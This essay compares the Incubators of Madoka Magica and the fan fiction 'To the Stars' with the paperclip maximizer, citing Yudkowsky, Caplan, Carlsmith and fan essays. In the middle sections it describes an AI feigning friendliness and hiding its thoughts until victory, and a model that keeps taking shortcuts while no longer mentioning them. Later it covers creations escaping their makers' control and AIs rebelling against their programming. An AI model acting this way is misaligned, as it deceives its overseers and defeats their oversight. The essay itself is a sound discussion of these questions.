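The paperclip maximizer, the best-known imaginary AI, has the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. LessWrong's reference article *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* traces the idea to a mailing-list post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The machine first makes itself more intelligent so that it can find better ways to make paperclips. Eventually it turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. It isn't hostile to people, but it has no use for them alive and can use their atoms.

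Even a very clever machine would keep this silly goal, because changing it would mean fewer paperclips in future, which is bad by the standard of the goal it has now. The general claim behind this is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence can serve almost any goal. Intelligence helps an agent find the means to its ends but doesn't determine what those ends are.

In March 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan answered Yudkowsky's case for worrying about AI. He agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but thought this a flimsy reason to worry, since humans aren't automatically nice either. A reader replied that people are nice to members of their own group because they depend on one another, and that an AI that didn't depend on people would have no such reason to be nice. This fits the Incubators fairly well, since they are most helpful to the magical girls whose grief cubes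 they need.

### Malice, means and arguments

Kyubey shares the paperclip maximizer's lack of malice. Ryouko's contract hurts her terribly, but Kyubey gains nothing from the pain and shows no sign of enjoying it. Urobuchi's remark that Kyubey isn't evil would be just as true of the paperclip maximizer.

Kyubey responds to arguments as the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect. It readily changes its mind about facts, as when it admits to Mami that it was wrong to criticise her rescue of Ryouko. But in the anime, no reproach from the girls makes it doubt that the contracts are worth the harm they cause. Evidence changes its beliefs about how to get energy but not its desire for it. Human fanatics can be equally stubborn, so this alone doesn't show that Kyubey has a machine's mind.

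The Incubators resemble a misaligned AI less closely in how they use people. A paperclip maximizer has no more use for a person's atoms than for a rock's, but the Incubators want something that, as far as they know, only humans have. In this they are more like farmers, and Kyubey itself compares the girls to livestock.

A fan writing as Mutopis judges Kyubey by Immanuel Kant's ethics in Puella Magi Wiki's *Philosophical Observations* (2011), a set of essays on the anime. Kant held that every person deserves respect and that nobody may treat people as mere instruments of the general happiness. By that standard Kyubey wrongs the girls, however many worlds it saves. Mutopis also retells Kant's example of a shopkeeper who could overcharge a child but doesn't, because word might get around and hurt his business. He does the right thing but earns no moral credit for it.

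The shopkeeper is an even better match for Hieronym's Incubators, who accept, and profit from, reforms that keep magical girls alive. He is safe to deal with as long as his customers talk to each other. In his exchange with Caplan, Yudkowsky worries that a paperclip maximizer would behave the same way for a time, persuading its programmers that it was friendly and hiding its real thoughts until it was almost certain to win.

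Most of Mutopis's essay compares Kyubey with two utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. On Mutopis's reading, Bentham would let the aliens enslave humanity outright if that saved the universe, while Mill would insist on individual liberty. Kyubey asks each girl for consent but tells her very little about what she is agreeing to, which Mutopis describes as using "Mill's means to attain Bentham's end".

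In March 2012 another fan, MrSP, objected that a creature that feels neither happiness nor grief has no reason to maximise anyone's happiness. According to MrSP, Kyubey wants to survive, and it asks for consent either because it must or because force would be more trouble. Mutopis replied that the desire to live is itself an emotion. But a goal need not involve any feeling. A chess program protects its king, presumably without being afraid of losing it. Of the two accounts, MrSP's describes something closer to an optimizer. It also agrees with the passage where the collective ranks survival above everything else, which readers quote in the story's forum thread, *To the Stars (Puella Magi Madoka Magica)*.

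Mutopis is more convincing about how Kyubey misleads people without lying. In the anime's ninth episode, Kyouko asks whether Sayaka, who has become a witch, can be brought back. Kyubey says it knows of no way, but adds that magic defies logic and that it wouldn't be surprised if something absurd happened. Kyouko takes this as grounds for hope, tries to save Sayaka, and dies. Kyubey had thought the attempt hopeless, and it stood to gain because Kyouko's death made Madoka more likely to contract.

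A rule about what an Incubator says may not change what it does. Hieronym doesn't draw the comparison, but something similar could happen when a company trains an AI. If the company penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model could stop taking shortcuts, or it could keep taking them and stop mentioning them.

### Is an alien goal enough to make an enemy?

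The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that the paperclip maximizer looks a lot like a total utilitarian. Given enough power, such a utilitarian would have a reason to turn the atoms in human bodies into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. So whether we call Kyubey a utilitarian or a misaligned AI makes less difference than one might think, since either would sacrifice a girl for a large enough gain. Carlsmith thinks that decent people have something else, which he calls niceness, meaning that they give some weight to what others want just because the others want it.

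Carlsmith also imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who love paperclips. They buy them with their own money and stack the boxes in their garages. Their neighbours may find this a waste, but a liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. Carlsmith concludes that we should separate the fear that AI will kill people and take what is theirs from the fear that it will fill the future with things we consider worthless.

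The Incubators' goal would hardly trouble a liberal society, which would find them odd but acceptable if they traded for energy with well-informed adults. They are objectionable because they approach girls of about fourteen and don't tell them most of what they would be giving up.

### The girls as the runaway AI

*Three Fables of Magical Girls and Longtermism*, the whimsical post that calls the anime's Kyubey a longtermist, also reverses the comparison by describing magical girls as mesa-optimizers in one of its fables. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that was created by another optimizing process and may have a goal of its own. For example, evolution favoured humans who left many descendants, but humans invented contraception.

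Kyubey creates magical girls because it wants energy. But it can't stop a wish once the contract is under way, and the girl may wish for something that doesn't serve its purpose. Madoka's wish abolished the witches that the Incubators relied on. In this fable, the Incubators are the reckless developers and the girls are the AI that escapes their control.

"Misaligned AI" isn't quite the right term, since the Incubators find girls who already want something badly and give them the power to get it, rather than giving them their goals. But the Incubators are reckless, and they remain so in Hieronym's story. TV Tropes' *To the Stars* guide reports that chapter 16 opens by saying that wishes can change the past, and speculates that the most powerful ones are those nobody knows about. The Incubators could therefore lose a great deal to a wish and never remember what they had lost, as already happened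 with Madoka's wish.

A commenter on the post says Homura "doesn't care about the lifetime of the universe" and just wants Madoka. Homura is at least as single-minded as Kyubey. Readers forgive her because they can see why anyone would love Madoka, and because she harms few people for most of the anime.

These readings all concern the anime. Few people seem to have compared Hieronym's Incubators with an AI. His readers on the forum discuss the Incubators' values and whether they lie, but the essays and comments that connect his story with AI are about the machines humans build in it.

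### Where the comparison breaks down

As far as anyone knows, nobody built the Incubators, so they are a poor illustration of one of the main worries about AI, that a machine may end up with a goal its makers didn't intend. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has said he meant the paperclip maximizer as a machine that humans had given some other goal, but whose internal workings ended up directed at paperclips instead. A girl facing Kyubey is in the same danger wherever its goals came from, but the remedies are different. Engineers can redesign an AI or decide not to switch it on, whereas the Incubators were among humans before humans had a civilisation.

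Mutopis guesses that an alien race made Kyubey and gave it rules to follow, and one of Hieronym's readers suspects that another species put the Incubators to work. If either is right, the Incubators may be aligned with the species that made them or put them to work, and doing exactly what it asked, with humans having no say in it.

The Incubators also differ from the paperclip maximizer in needing living humans. A real AI would need them too at first, to run its power stations and make its chips, so the Incubators may be a fair picture of that early period. However, an AI could build robots to replace its human workers, while the Incubators searched countless species and found no substitute for human emotion.

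The Incubators also have not seized control of the Earth, most likely because conquest would gain them little. They need wishes that girls sincerely want to make, and human schools, laws and armies now do much of the recruiting. An AI that people had come to rely on might also get most of what it wanted without a coup. Yudkowsky would reply that a clever AI shows no hostility until it is almost sure of victory, so centuries of peace prove little. That explanation fits the Incubators poorly, because they were far more advanced than humans from the start and had no reason to wait.

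The hardest difference to explain away is that humans also have a reason to want the heat death delayed. LessWrong's article offers a partial answer: a worthwhile goal can still be dangerous if it is the only one an optimizer has. A machine whose only goal was to eliminate cancer could achieve it by vaporising every human being. Still, people can reject the paperclip maximizer's project entirely, whereas they can object to Kyubey's only over the harm it does and who suffers it. The girls suffer within their own lifetimes, while most of the benefit goes to beings who will live billions of years later and may not be human. Anyone who thinks this unfair has to say how much they would sacrifice to keep the universe going, and whom they would ask to make the sacrifice.

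### The AIs that humans built

Humans in Hieronym's story have also had an ordinary misaligned AI. In the Pretoria Scandal, a machine got people killed. In an interview dated 2146, the computer scientist Vladimir Volokhov recalls that the machine understood people would disapprove of what it had done, "but it never understood why". It seems much more like Kyubey than the paperclip maximizer does, since Kyubey has the same difficulty understanding Mami's unhappiness about recruiting.

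Volokhov was so disturbed by the news that he lay awake all night. The next night he stayed late in his laboratory, drinking coffee and going through AI memory dumps with Laplace, the lab's own AI, and suddenly saw the answer. He took another year to work it out properly as the Trusted Computing Framework, which lets engineers verify that an AI has human values. Volokhov says that Laplace did the grunt work, and complains that the Turing Award didn't admit machines. He doesn't mention that Laplace predated the framework, so nobody could verify the values of the AI that helped him develop it.

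A note to the interview adds that the MSY has confirmed a strong match between the timing of Volokhov's insight and a wish made that same day by a girl who has asked to remain anonymous. Humanity therefore probably owes its trustworthy AIs to a contract with an Incubator, an option real researchers don't have. The Incubators need not have cared about AI safety to grant the wish on their usual terms.

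A commenter on *Three Fables* describes Volokhov's solution as a chain of AIs that design other AIs within a provably error-correcting framework until the output stabilises. As an illustration that is not from the story, let *F*(*A*) be the AI that *A* designs under the framework. The chain runs from *A* to *F*(*A*), then to *F*(*F*(*A*)), and so on, until it reaches an AI for which

*F*(*A*) = *A*.

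The values have stopped drifting at that point, but they aren't necessarily good. A paperclip maximizer would design a successor that also maximized paperclips, so its values would be stable from the first step. The error correction has to rule out such results and pull each design towards human values, so people's trust in every AI depends on the framework. Later in the story, they learn that the framework is compromised. This could be worse than dealing with an Incubator, because people put AIs in charge of the economy on the basis of their certification and never gave the Incubators that role.

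The founders of Governance didn't rely on verified values alone. alicemaz's *governance ideology*, an undated essay on Hieronym's world government, quotes a passage about their rejection of a "Utilitarian AI Technocracy". Governance aims for results as close as possible to the Technocracy's, but it works through committees of human and AI representatives, and citizens can look up the meeting behind any decision. The human representatives must pass regular checks that they are still sane, functioning people when disconnected from the network. alicemaz admires this as government by computation that keeps human moral intuitions at its centre.

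The safeguards are weaker than they sound. Meetings run at enormous speed, and according to the passage, people can understand them "at least theoretically". In a grave enough emergency, the representatives would merge into a single sovereign mind, which is more or less the Technocracy that the founders rejected. Even in normal times, the AIs' reasoning can resemble the Incubators'. In chapter 1 of *To the Stars*, an economic planning AI recommends cutting every household's allowance, noting that morale will suffer but that "civic unrest will remain nominal", and the committee adopts the plan unanimously.

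Hieronym thus seems to place the alignment problem as much in institutions as in machines. Checking an AI's values helps only if the check is sound, and somebody must still decide whose values to check for. TV Tropes describes a group of AIs in the Freedom Alliance, the losing side in the wars that led to Governance. Horrified by the atrocities of the Alliance's ruling elite, they rebelled against their programming and defected to the enemy, which made them misaligned by the elite's standards.
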